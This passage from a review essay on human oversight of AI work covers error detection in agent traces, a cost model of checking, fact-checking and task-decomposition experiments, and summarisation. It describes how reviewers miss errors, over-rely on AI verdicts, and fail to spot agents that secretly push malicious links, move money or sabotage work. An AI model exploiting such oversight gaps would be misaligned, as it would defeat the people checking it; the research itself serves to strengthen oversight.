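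In the first study, participants had the agent work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of those participants noticed, but none of them found the right answer. The trace contained the steps but was long and repetitive, and people tended to look closely only when the final answer seemed odd.

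The second study compared three shorter ways of presenting a finished task. With a flowchart of the agent's steps, people recognised 39% of wrong answers as wrong. With a written explanation linked to screenshots, they recognised 52%, and with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, 65%. On these wrong answers, people took about nine minutes per task with the list, compared with seven with the flowchart and five with the explanation. Each design had different tasks, so the comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, which helps to explain why they missed the error.

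Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new display around the requirements and assumptions and tested it in the third study. With it, people found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster. Their accuracy rose by 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful, though with 12 participants they could easily have missed a moderate improvement. People who overlooked an error with the new display were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than people who overlooked one without it.

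Both tools let people get through cases faster, but the court assistant did more to close the gap. It raised the students' accuracy while they spent less time, so part of their shortfall came from the effort of finding evidence. The new display saved people time but left their accuracy about the same. It therefore closed little or none of the gap on the cases they reviewed, and it did not remove whatever made them overlook errors.

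The difference matters because an error can survive either when nobody reads the case or when somebody reads it and misses the error. Suppose reviewers can read 100 of 1,000 cases, one case in ten contains an error, and reviewers notice 60% of the errors they come across. They will catch six errors. A display that cuts reading time by a quarter would let them read 133 cases and catch eight. But if there were only 100 cases, they would catch six with or without the display and would just finish earlier with it. At Anthropic's volumes, the same cut in reading time would raise the number of transcripts read from 50 a week to about 67, or reduce the staff needed to read every flag from 625 to about 469.

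Misplaced confidence can reduce this gain. Reviewers who feel sure of a wrong answer have no reason to ask for a second opinion, and an organisation that sends only doubtful cases for further review will not send theirs. A useful follow-up would require reviewers to spend the saved minutes on the same case. Whether their accuracy rose would show if they had been short of time or had some other problem, perhaps not knowing what to look for. Shlegeris asks for research of this kind, on how the quality of human oversight changes with the resources spent on it, and suggests searching code for hidden backdoors as a test case.

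### Why spare time goes unused when errors are rare

Overseers with spare time may still not use it for checking, particularly if they seldom find anything wrong. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking would minimise the total time lost, including the time others later spend dealing with missed errors.

In this model, an AI system's draft contains an error with probability q. If there is an error, the checker takes κ minutes to find it on average, and the chance of having found it after V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). This means that each further minute of checking is less productive than the one before. An error that the checker finds takes R minutes to repair, while one that slips through costs c minutes later on. The best time to stop is when another minute of checking saves, on average, exactly one minute of later trouble:

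best checking time = κ × ln(q ÷ q†), where q† = κ ÷ (c − R)

The threshold q† is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if missed, so the threshold is about 0.85%. The table applies the formula to four error rates.

| AI's error rate | Best checking time per draft | Share of errors found | Errors missed per 10,000 drafts |
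|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 85 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 85 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 85 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 50 |

As the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the checker goes from finding nearly all the errors to about one in seven. The number missed stays the same, because the checker uses the whole improvement to spend less time checking. This happens even though the checker is diligent and judges the AI accurately. Extra capacity would make no difference, because the checker already stops when another minute of checking isn't worth the errors it would catch.

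Making checking easier helps. If finding an error took two and a half minutes on average instead of five, the number missed at the three higher error rates would fall by half, to about 42. Higher stakes also justify more checking. If a missed error wasted 1,000 hours instead of ten, the best checking time at a 1% error rate would be about 24 minutes. But checkers often don't bear the loss from a missed error themselves. A checker who stood to lose only an hour would stop checking once the AI's error rate fell to 10%.

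Lijo tested two of the model's predictions, but only on AI reviewers. An AI reviewer checked briefs, each containing nine figures, against companies' official filings. When the instructions gave the true error rate, it checked more figures as the rate rose, though it tended to check all or none. When they understated the rate by a factor of ten, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the stated rate was correct. Lijo acknowledges that this is not direct evidence about people.

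Better evidence about people comes from breast cancer screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half showed cancer, they missed 12% of the cancers. They knew the second session was a test, which may account for some of the difference. But radiologists have strong reasons to look for cancer in ordinary work, so weak incentives probably don't fully explain the difference, and people also seem to notice less when they expect to find nothing.

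Rarity alone doesn't explain why the Los Angeles court missed serious defects. In a random sample of 92 requests for default judgment, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough for rejection, and the court had rejected none of them. Serious defects were about as rare in the cases given to the students, yet the unaided students rejected eight out of 11 defective cases, though they also wrongly rejected 18% of the valid ones. The students had more time and an explicit checklist, and they knew that researchers would score their answers. A checklist and a few more minutes might improve the court's record considerably.

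One remedy is to show reviewers errors more often. The US Transportation Security Administration inserts fake images of weapons into airport screeners' live X-ray feeds and records how often the screeners notice them. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies similarly plant flaws in agents' work and count how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They know of no published test of this kind on people who review agents' work. If one real case in 1,000 contains an error, adding about 19 flawed cases to every 1,000 would raise the error rate to about one in 50 while increasing the workload by only 2%.

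Planted errors are mainly useful for measuring vigilance, and they may overstate it, since people behave differently when they suspect a test. One planted error in every 50 cases may also be too few to keep reviewers alert, since the radiologists improved when half the cases were positive. And practice on planted flaws may not help reviewers catch real flaws of a kind that nobody thought to plant.

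## Supplying facts through search

Extra time helps overseers only if they can use it to find the facts that decide the case. Almost anyone can use a search engine, so a new search tool is worth having only if it finds evidence people would have missed or saves them effort. The most detailed test of such a tool is in *Human-AI Complementarity*, in which Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed people different parts of an AI fact-checker's work.

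### The sentences and the AI fact-checker

The cases were 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini gave its users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical claim, from an explanation of why some lakes are green, is that phosphorus and nitrogen fertilise algae. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label was treated as correct. In the talk *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers describes the arrangement as a kind of sandwich, with the AI between ordinary raters and experts. The team chose fact-checking partly because its answers are less open to dispute than opinions about quality. That makes it a good task for studying search, but it probably requires less judgement than approving a software design.

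The AI fact-checker is a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team trained on fact-checks written by people. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for material that supports or contradicts each claim, and keeps issuing queries until it has enough to decide.
3. It picks out the most useful quotations. Software confirms that each one appears word for word in the search results.
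4. It explains, claim by claim, how the quotations bear on the sentence.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it is accurate.

The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded the outputs that broke the required format (about a third), and took the most common verdict among the rest. They used the share of remaining runs that gave this verdict as the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 remaining runs returned "accurate", the verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

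### One rater, several raters and the AI

For the first wave of the experiment, Jain and colleagues recruited 475 people through Prolific, choosing them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The participants worked without the AI fact-checker but could search the web, so they fell short even with access to a search engine.

A single rater was right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%, a gap of 12.6 points. Each sentence had an average of 5.5 ratings, and the majority answer was right 80.6% of the time. Pooling the ratings therefore closed 5.5 points, or 44% of the gap, without any tool. An appendix lists the majority answer's accuracy as 84.7% without explaining the difference. If that is correct, pooling closed 76% of the gap.

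Pooling removes mistakes that one rater makes and most others don't, such as misreading a page or giving up on a search too early, but not mistakes that most raters share. If five raters each had a 75.1% chance of being right about every sentence, and their mistakes were unrelated, their majority would be right about 90% of the time. Both reported figures are lower, so raters must have tended to go wrong on the same sentences. The evidence for those sentences may have been hard to find, or most people may have misread it in the same way, but which of these happened can't be determined from the votes alone.

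The AI's confidence was a fairly good guide to where it needed help. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the pooled raters 71.3%. On the other 1,638 sentences, the figures work out at about 92% for the AI and 82% for the raters. Routing the 280 to the raters and leaving the rest to the AI gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%, a small but statistically significant improvement on the AI alone. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which slightly inflates the result, but routing at a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

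Routing by confidence failed in Shi and colleagues' tests, perhaps because they used general-purpose models and measured confidence by checking agreement across at most five answers. The DeepMind team measured it from dozens of runs of a model trained specifically for the task.

### What raters did with each part of the AI's work

In the second wave, ten separate groups rated the 611 sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower. One group worked unaided. Another saw the AI's search queries and results, and a third saw those along with the quotations the AI had selected. Six groups saw various combinations of its reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last group saw two full outputs arguing for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate between AIs. The instructions warned every aided group that the AI could make mistakes.

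The table gives the accuracy of single raters on the 280 sentences that routing would send to people. The 45% figure is calculated from the other figures in its row.

| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All 280 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

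Search results and quotations helped raters when the AI was right. When it was wrong, raters corrected it slightly more often with this evidence, though the increase was not statistically significant. Adding the reasoning and verdicts helped more when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters corrected it at a rate slightly below chance. Despite the warnings, they followed the AI into mistakes they would not have made alone.

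The AI may find the right page but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who sees only the quotation can still draw the right one. This may be why the quotations did no harm when the AI's verdict was wrong. The researchers could not check this because they sorted the sentences by the AI's final verdict, not by the quality of its evidence.

The raters who saw only the search results, without selected quotations, were right 68.7% of the time, hardly better than unaided raters, yet they spent longer on each sentence than any other group. The useful part of the AI's work was evidently picking out the few passages that mattered. All nine displays slowed raters down, whereas the Los Angeles court's assistant saved time.

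Poor motivation explains little of the shortfall. In another test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to the hourly rate to anyone who got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unaided accuracy on the 280 sentences rose only from 67.3% to 68.9%, which could be chance. The bonus helped unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong, raising their accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%, but it did not stop people from over-relying on the display with reasoning and verdicts.

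The 6-point gain from search results and quotations was statistically significant (p = 0.023), but nine displays were compared with the same baseline, so this is weaker evidence than the same result from a single test. The overall difference between this display and the one with reasoning and verdicts could also be due to chance. The evidence that the two displays had different effects when the AI was wrong is much stronger.

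A follow-up with 264 people collected enough ratings to pool by majority vote. With search results and quotations, individual raters were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences, and the majority vote was right on 84.5%. Combining these majority answers with the AI's answers on the other sentences gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when unaided people rated the 280. This is a case of synergy, but people who had taken part before could join the follow-up, so practice may account for some of the two-point gain.

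### What practice changed

Raters in the third wave came from the same pool but had more fact-checking experience, some of it from other teams' projects. Without assistance, a single rater was now right on 82.7% of all the sentences.

| Who rated the 1,918 sentences | Accuracy | Points of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, first wave | 75.1% | 0 |
| Several raters, first wave | 80.6% | 5.5 |
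| One rater, after practice | 82.7% | 7.6 |
| Several raters, after practice | 85.8% | 10.7 |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% | 12.6 |

The 5.5 points closed by pooling and the 7.6 closed by practice would together exceed the whole gap, but they cannot be added because they come from different waves and partly remove the same mistakes. Practised raters make fewer of the individual mistakes that a vote would correct, and pooling raised their accuracy by only 3.1 points. The gain credited to practice is also uncertain, because the researchers did not randomly assign how much practice people got, and weaker raters may have been less likely to come back. The last step is especially approximate, because the 85.8% comes from the appendix that gives the higher pooled figure for the first wave.

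After practice, the search results and quotations no longer helped. On the 280 difficult sentences, practised raters were right 74.1% of the time without assistance, and seeing the search results and quotations made no significant difference. The fullest display, which also showed reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, reduced their accuracy to 70.0%. Without the confidence scores, the drop was smaller and not statistically significant. With routing and pooled raters, overall accuracy was 90.3% without assistance, 90.5% with search results and quotations, and about 89% with either of the fuller displays.

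Experienced raters working alone did about as well on the difficult sentences (74.1%) as less experienced raters with the AI's quotations (73.3%). The most likely explanation is that people who have checked many sentences learn what to search for and which passages to take seriously, so they gain little from an AI that does this for them. They may also learn the rules of the task, such as that one false claim makes the whole sentence inaccurate.

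Practised raters, when pooled, were only 1.9 points behind the AI, about 15% of the original 12.6-point gap, so little of that gap looks like a fixed shortage of judgement. Practice probably taught them some judgement too, since judgement includes deciding what to check, but this would be judgement that ordinary people could acquire by doing the job.

Poor judgement could explain more of the errors on the difficult sentences, where the AI is a poor reference. Even with quotations to read, the majority of raters in the follow-up were wrong on 15.5% of the 280 sentences, or about 43. Some of these mistakes may be due to missing evidence or errors in the answer key. In the rest, most raters had the relevant passage but drew the wrong conclusion from it, so better search would not have helped them.

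### Passages compared with explanations

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) first showed the contrast between evidence and verdicts, using a much older AI model. The study split 80 people into five groups and had each person judge 20 claims. The claims came from a game in which players used facts from Wikipedia to write statements meant to fool other players. One group saw only the claims, another also saw ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia, and a third saw an explanation by ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) that included its verdict.

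People judged claims correctly 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with the passages and 74% with the explanation. ChatGPT's own verdicts were right 78% of the time, so each tool closed roughly three-quarters of the 19-point gap between unaided people and ChatGPT. Checking a claim took one minute with the explanation and two and a half minutes with the passages.

When ChatGPT was wrong, people with its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people with passages and 49% for people with neither. The explanation looks like the better tool only on overall accuracy and speed. People given both the passages and the explanation were still right only 43% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong, and they took 2.7 minutes per claim.

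The passages brought a gain of 14 points, compared with 6 for the quotations in the DeepMind experiment, but the baselines were very different. Si and colleagues compared having passages with having no information, so their result measures the value of having facts. The DeepMind raters could already search the web, and the quotations tested how much it helped to have somebody else find the facts.

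Si and colleagues' results also suggest why people fail when they have passages to read. The ten passages contained all the evidence needed for 81.5% of the claims, and people did worse on the rest. Better retrieval could fix that. But when people had both the passages and a correct explanation and still answered wrongly, the most common cause was misreading the evidence (38%), ahead of not having enough evidence (29%).

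Results from newer experiments are more mixed. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), 162 people checked details that an AI had extracted from articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third had an AI-written explanation.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
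|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted as correct | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | about 74% | about 81% | about 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. People with explanations missed far more errors, but they also accepted nearly all the correct answers, which kept their overall score up. The last row follows from the two rows above it and the 30% error rate, and the researchers' own statistical test confirms that the explanation group was significantly worse at catching errors than either of the other groups.

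This experiment probably exaggerates the danger of explanations. Irons and colleagues told participants that a second AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but they instructed that AI to justify the answer. A tool that checked the answers would have supported fewer of the wrong ones. Passages had a weakness too. For answers that drew together material from across an article, people did best with the full text. Its advantage was statistically significant over explanations but not over the three paragraphs, though it makes sense that a few paragraphs can leave out something important.

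*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) found no such harm from explanations. The 208 participants saw an AI's verdict on a claim and chose whether to use it or do more research. All of them could open two evidence documents with a click. Participants who also saw explanations relied on the AI's wrong verdicts 32% or 39% of the time, depending on the type of explanation, compared with 36% for those who saw none. These differences were not statistically significant.

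Easy access to the evidence may have protected people from over-reliance here, since all but three opened at least some of it. Explanations did reduce how much they read, though. Without one, 83% of people opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% with one. The task also encouraged caution, because the AI was wrong on half the claims and often reported low certainty, and people could ask for more research instead of committing to an answer. Warren and colleagues show that explanations need not cause over-reliance when evidence is easy to reach. But an overseer who must approve or reject a case, and whose AI is nearly always right, has less reason to open the documents.

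### Questions that a search engine does not answer

In all these experiments, an ordinary reader could understand the evidence once they had it. The GPQA benchmark, which Rein and colleagues published in 2023, tests cases where they can't. Its graduate-level, multiple-choice science questions are written to be "Google-proof", meaning that looking things up should not be enough to answer them.

According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, people with PhDs in the relevant subject scored 65%, while skilled people from outside the subject scored 34% even with access to the web. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, so someone who knew 12% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score 34%. Web access clearly left most of the gap between the two groups open, but these scores don't show how much it helped, because there is no score for the second group without it.

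Artificial Analysis reports these scores for the "Diamond" set, a selection of 198 questions, but they more likely describe a broader set. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a question qualified for Diamond only if the expert checkers answered it correctly and at most one of three non-experts did, so the experts' score on Diamond would be close to 100% by design.

For example, one of Vals AI's published sample questions gives the lifetimes of two quantum states and asks which difference in energy would be large enough to tell them apart. The answer depends on a standard relation in physics, which is that the shorter a state's lifetime, the less sharply defined its energy. Physics textbooks give the formula, and the arithmetic takes a minute. But the question doesn't mention the relation, so a non-physicist has no obvious term to search for and would struggle to recognise the right formula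 among the many that a search on quantum states returns. The code reviewer who had no reason to look up libuv's close function was in the same position.

Practice made raters better at checking everyday facts, but a few hours of it would not give them a physicist's expertise. The non-experts lacked both knowledge and the judgement to tell which knowledge applied, and the benchmark doesn't measure the two separately. A tool that identified the right principle for them might close much of the gap. But it would also be doing some of their reasoning, and they would have little means of checking whether the principle was right.

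These results date from when AI was much weaker. In Vals AI's table, GPT-3.5, which generated the explanations in Si and colleagues' study, scores 30.6% on the Diamond questions. A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, which DeepMind used to build its fact-checker, scores 58.3%. The best model that Artificial Analysis lists, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scores 96.3%. Vals AI has stopped testing new models on these questions because the top scores are now close to the maximum.

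A model that scores 96.3% on 198 questions gets about seven wrong, and a non-expert who copied its answers would get the same ones wrong.

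## Easing the load on memory by dividing the task

An overseer with access to every relevant fact can still miss an error that shows only when someone connects two distant passages. The reviewer of the Bun rewrite faced this problem, having to remember a placeholder and notice that nothing ever replaced it. One remedy is to divide the job into questions that people can answer without keeping the rest in mind, and then combine the answers.

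### From 15-minute answers to whole books

Researchers call this approach factored cognition. *Factored Cognition*, which describes a project at the research non-profit Ought, begins with the questions one person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. That is long enough to look up facts and do calculations, but too short to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Ought studied whether many people, each contributing a little without knowing the big picture, could together solve difficult problems. Ought (2018) explained in a progress update that the approach is attractive for oversight because such people can also supervise each piece.

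*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to books that averaged more than 100,000 words. The model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, could take in only about 1,500 words at a time, so software cut each book into chunks. The model summarised each chunk, then summarised the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. If each round shortens the text eightfold, three rounds turn 100,000 words into about 200. People trained the model by writing summaries or choosing the better of two, and they judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Having them read whole books would have cost more than 50 times as much per judgement.

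Wu and colleagues had two people read each of 40 new books and rate the summaries out of seven. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, but on average they were significantly worse than summaries written by people. They also scored lower than the separate pieces had, because mistakes in the early rounds carried over into the later ones, so approving every piece did not guarantee a good summary of the whole book.

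When a book is summarized in pieces, both the model and the person checking its work can miss context from outside the passage. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A person checking the summary against the same passage would have had little reason to object. Wu and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which love or resentment builds up through small details, each too minor to be included in a chapter summary.

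Isolating the pieces has advantages too. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) had an AI model answer each subquestion in a fresh context, where misleading details of the original question were less likely to influence it unnoticed. But a fresh context also leaves out useful details, such as the fact that the scene is a ball.

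Several current tools use the same structure. *TreeReader* (2025) turns an academic paper into layers of summaries and shows the source of each point when the reader hovers over it. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that summarising agents' runs in layers made AI monitors more accurate. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), software developers often divide the work before it starts, giving agents small tasks so they can review only the output instead of watching the agent work.

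### Sharing subtasks between people and GPT-5-mini

Xu and colleagues tested dividing the task on 1,886 questions from nine datasets, which covered long-text reading, fact search, reasoning puzzles, academic subjects and deception detection. They left one dataset out of the main comparison because GPT-5-mini scored 98.3% on it. More than 420 people answered the questions without the experimental assistance, but they could search the web and use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on AI alone. GPT-5-mini scored 19 points higher than their majority answers on the 952 test questions.

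The researchers tried assistance only where the AI was least confident, which left 122 test questions. Their main method, subtask delegation, had three steps:

1. GPT-5-mini divided the question into subtasks, answered each one and gave its confidence in the answer.
2. A person answered the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%. The person could also see the other answers and override them.
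3. GPT-5-mini combined everything into a final answer.

The average question had almost nine subtasks, and a fifth of them went to people. A separate group saw the AI's two most likely answers to the whole question, with a short explanation of each, before giving their own answer. The table shows how many questions each approach got right, calculated from the reported percentages. The human columns use majority votes.

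| Task (number of questions) | Unaided | Two likeliest answers | Subtasks | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long reading (16) | 6 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| Fact search (20) | 9 | 6 | 11 | 6 |
| Hard academic questions (11) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reasoning puzzles (46) | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Graduate science (12) | 6 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Detecting deception (17) | 9 | 13 | 0 | 14 |
| All (122) | 43 | 47 | 36 | 46 |

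Dividing the task into subtasks raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on long reading (four more correct answers), 10 on fact search (two more) and 18 on the hard academic questions (two more). But accuracy fell by 41.7 points on graduate science and from 35.2% to 29.5% overall, so the method widened the gap between the overseers and the AI.

The gain on long reading is weak evidence that dividing a task eases the load on memory, because people were given only 0.5% of the reading subtasks and the AI wrote the final answers. Those answers were exactly as accurate as the ones it gave without help. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks directed people to the relevant passages. They may be right, but the experiment can't show whether those people could then judge the story better themselves.

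People contributed much more to fact search, where they received almost half of the subtasks. The combined answers beat both the AI and the unaided group, which is the goal of dividing the task, but they beat the unaided group by only two questions. The two successes on hard academic questions were about a particular note in a Scarlatti sonata and the permeability of textiles, and dividing these questions gave people something specific to look up.

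Among the graduate science questions, the only success was a chemical synthesis whose steps could become subtasks. The other questions required people to satisfy several technical constraints at once. On some of them, the AI was at least 90% confident about every subtask, asked for no help and still reached the wrong answer. The size of the loss is uncertain because the right answer was always the first option, so unaided people who habitually picked it would have seemed to know the science.

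Sending the parts to specialists might work better. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* divides the work by expertise. An expert who can't identify the right answer can still help by ruling out a wrong one.

Showing people two likely answers helped almost as much on long reading, and with this method people gave the final answers themselves. With a suggested answer, they knew what to look for and could check one idea against the text without having to remember all of it. But people relied on the suggestions too much. When the AI was wrong, 61% of responses still adopted one of its suggestions. Subtasks did not lead to this over-reliance, but they also did not help people benefit from the AI's correct answers. On questions the AI got right, individual accuracy was 35.8% with subtasks, compared with 43.5% unaided.

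Most of these differences are too small to support firm conclusions about particular tasks. Only 46 people tested the two suggestions, and only 59 tested the subtasks. All were lay raters with fact-checking experience, and specialists might have done much better on the science. Even the full test set was too small for its main purpose. Xu and colleagues estimate that it had a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain as small as the 0.4 points they got from routing questions between people and the AI. The result on deception is harder to attribute to chance.

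### A question that divides and one that does not

Xu and colleagues give "Who won the presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born?" as an example of a question that chains facts. One person can find that Pelosi was born in 1940, and another, who has never heard of Pelosi, can find that Franklin Roosevelt won the election that year. Each part has one answer that anybody can check, and combining them requires no further decision.

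Some chains of facts are harder. Shi and colleagues describe a question about a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after an unnamed Danish singer and 60 years after an unnamed Danish film producer. Many people fit each description. Three raters using Gemini's subtasks each relied on a different fact that the AI had filled in, and each arrived at a different wrong director. Gemini answered the undivided question correctly.

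In one conversation, an AI tutor discusses gardening while secretly trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The overseer has to say whether the tutor's behaviour is suspicious. GPT-5-mini divided this task into ten subtasks on topics such as removing weeds, choosing ground cover and keeping cats away. The answers could all be correct without revealing anything about the tutor's intentions.

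The same thing happened when an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about the content of the conversation, such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, but none about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The questions it had chosen were easy and it answered all of them confidently, so none went to the people who might have noticed the missing one.

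The paper's main text reports no gain on deception, but the detailed figures show that all 17 final answers were wrong. These were yes-or-no questions, so guessing would have got eight or nine right on average. The combined answers probably did not address the questions at all.

A better way to divide the gardening conversation might be to ask separately whether the user wanted a link, whether it leads where the tutor says it does, and whether the tutor keeps bringing it up. But somebody has to suspect the link before thinking of these questions. Choosing how to divide the task takes judgement about what to check and what matters. Division can spare an overseer from remembering the whole conversation only if somebody has first made that choice well. If an AI system makes it, the system also controls which parts of the evidence people examine.

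Better instructions can prevent the worst of this. In the later version that Shi and colleagues tested, the AI first states the overall objective, then explains how each subtask relates to it. On transcripts of agents that might be sabotaging their work, people using this version were right 71.7% of the time, compared with about 61% unaided. Gemini alone was also right 71.7% of the time, so they may just have been following it. On another deception test, people scored 48.0% with this version and 46.9% unaided, both no better than chance.

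The sabotage scores also depend on questionable labels. Xu and colleagues labelled transcripts from the same source as deceptive only if the agent's sabotage succeeded. Shi and colleagues found a transcript that contained a real data leak but was not labelled suspicious, apparently for the same reason. A rater who correctly flagged a failed attempt would therefore be marked wrong.

Dividing a task can steer people even when the subtasks keep the objective in view. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, raters had to choose which of two replies a user had preferred. The user was worried that writing for streaming services had changed the art. The first reply engaged with this point, while the second opened with generic reassurance. All three unaided raters chose the first, as the user had. Gemini's subtasks asked which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy and detail, and then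 which was better overall, and Gemini filled in the second reply as the answer to both. All three aided raters chose the second reply. They took between one and six minutes, compared with at most 80 seconds for the unaided raters, but did not use the extra time to check Gemini's answers independently.

Some evidence is visible only when the parts of a task are viewed together. Suppose an agent may spend up to $250 without approval and makes 40 payments of $240 to the same supplier. Reviewers who each see one payment will approve all 40. To catch the problem, someone has to look at the payments together or know in advance to ask for the total. For detecting deception, Xu and colleagues suggest keeping the conversation whole and having an AI highlight suspicious passages and changes in behaviour. This would reduce how much the reader has to remember without removing the context, but they have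 not tested it.

### What a summary leaves out

Summaries also ease the load on memory, by giving the overseer less to remember. Anthropic's reviewers already rely on AI-written summaries of agents' transcripts, though whether that is safe depends on what the summaries leave out.

Rewriting a difficult text without shortening it much seems to help readers. In Google's *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), 4,563 people read either original texts or AI-simplified versions and then answered questions about them. The researchers concluded that simplification can make complex information easier to understand. The results held whether or not people could look back at the text, so the benefit probably came more from better understanding than from better recall.

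Readers in *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) also liked simpler text, preferring the AI's version for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. But the AI sometimes replaced exact terms with vaguer ones. An overseer checking a claim about an "NP-hard" problem, for example, needs that term because it names a precise class of computing problems, which a general phrase about difficulty would not identify. Neither experiment asked people to find an AI's mistakes, so neither shows that simplified text makes oversight more accurate.

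Shortening a text is riskier. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten AI models with the original research. The models often dropped details that limited a finding's scope, so a result about the people in one study could become a claim about people in general. Even when told to be accurate, three of the models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, although all ten are now well behind the best available.

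Tests on famous books may make summaries look more dependable than they are. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared summaries that AI models wrote from a book's full text with summaries they wrote from memory. AI judges generally preferred those based on the text, but for *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few others they often preferred those written from memory. A model summarizing an agent's latest run has no such memory of it and must rely on reading it.

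Links to the source, like those in TreeReader, let a reader check what a summary contains. They help much less with finding what is missing, because a missing statement can't carry a link. *OmitEHR* (2026) tests a tool for finding omissions in AI-written summaries of 25 hospital stays. The tool proposed ten possible omissions for each summary, and two doctors reviewed them independently. In 24 of the 25 cases, both doctors confirmed at least one omission as clinically meaningful. A comparison system built on GPT-5-mini found such an omission in only 12 cases.

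Someone reading only the summaries would have been unlikely to notice these gaps. With the tool, the doctors could see them without searching the whole record, but they still had to judge which ones mattered. Of the 250 omissions the tool proposed, 141 seemed meaningful to at least one doctor and only 71 to both.

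## Deciding whether the tool should recommend an answer

Anyone who builds tools for overseers has to decide how much of the judgment to leave to the overseer. The tool that searched hospital summaries for omissions left two doctors to decide which omissions mattered. Its designers could also have had it recommend whether to accept each summary. That would have saved the doctors work, but they might have accepted a bad summary because the tool recommended it.

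### Four stages of help

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offer a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. The four stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The framework could be applied, for example, to a person checking the payments an AI agent makes on a company's invoices.

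| Stage | What a tool could do for the person checking |
|---|---|
| Gathering | Show the invoice, the contract and earlier payments to the same supplier |
| Analysing | Add up the payments and compare the total with the contract |
| Choosing | Recommend blocking the latest payment |
| Acting | Block it |

Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. At the choosing stage, a tool might list several options, recommend one, or act on its own choice unless the overseer objects. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes what people do as well as taking over some of it. Once a tool recommends blocking the payment, for example, the overseer has to judge the tool as well as the payment.

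In the DeepMind fact-checking experiment, the search results and quotations belong to the first two stages and the AI's verdicts to the third. Raters agreed with the AI more often when it was wrong if they also saw its reasoning and verdicts.

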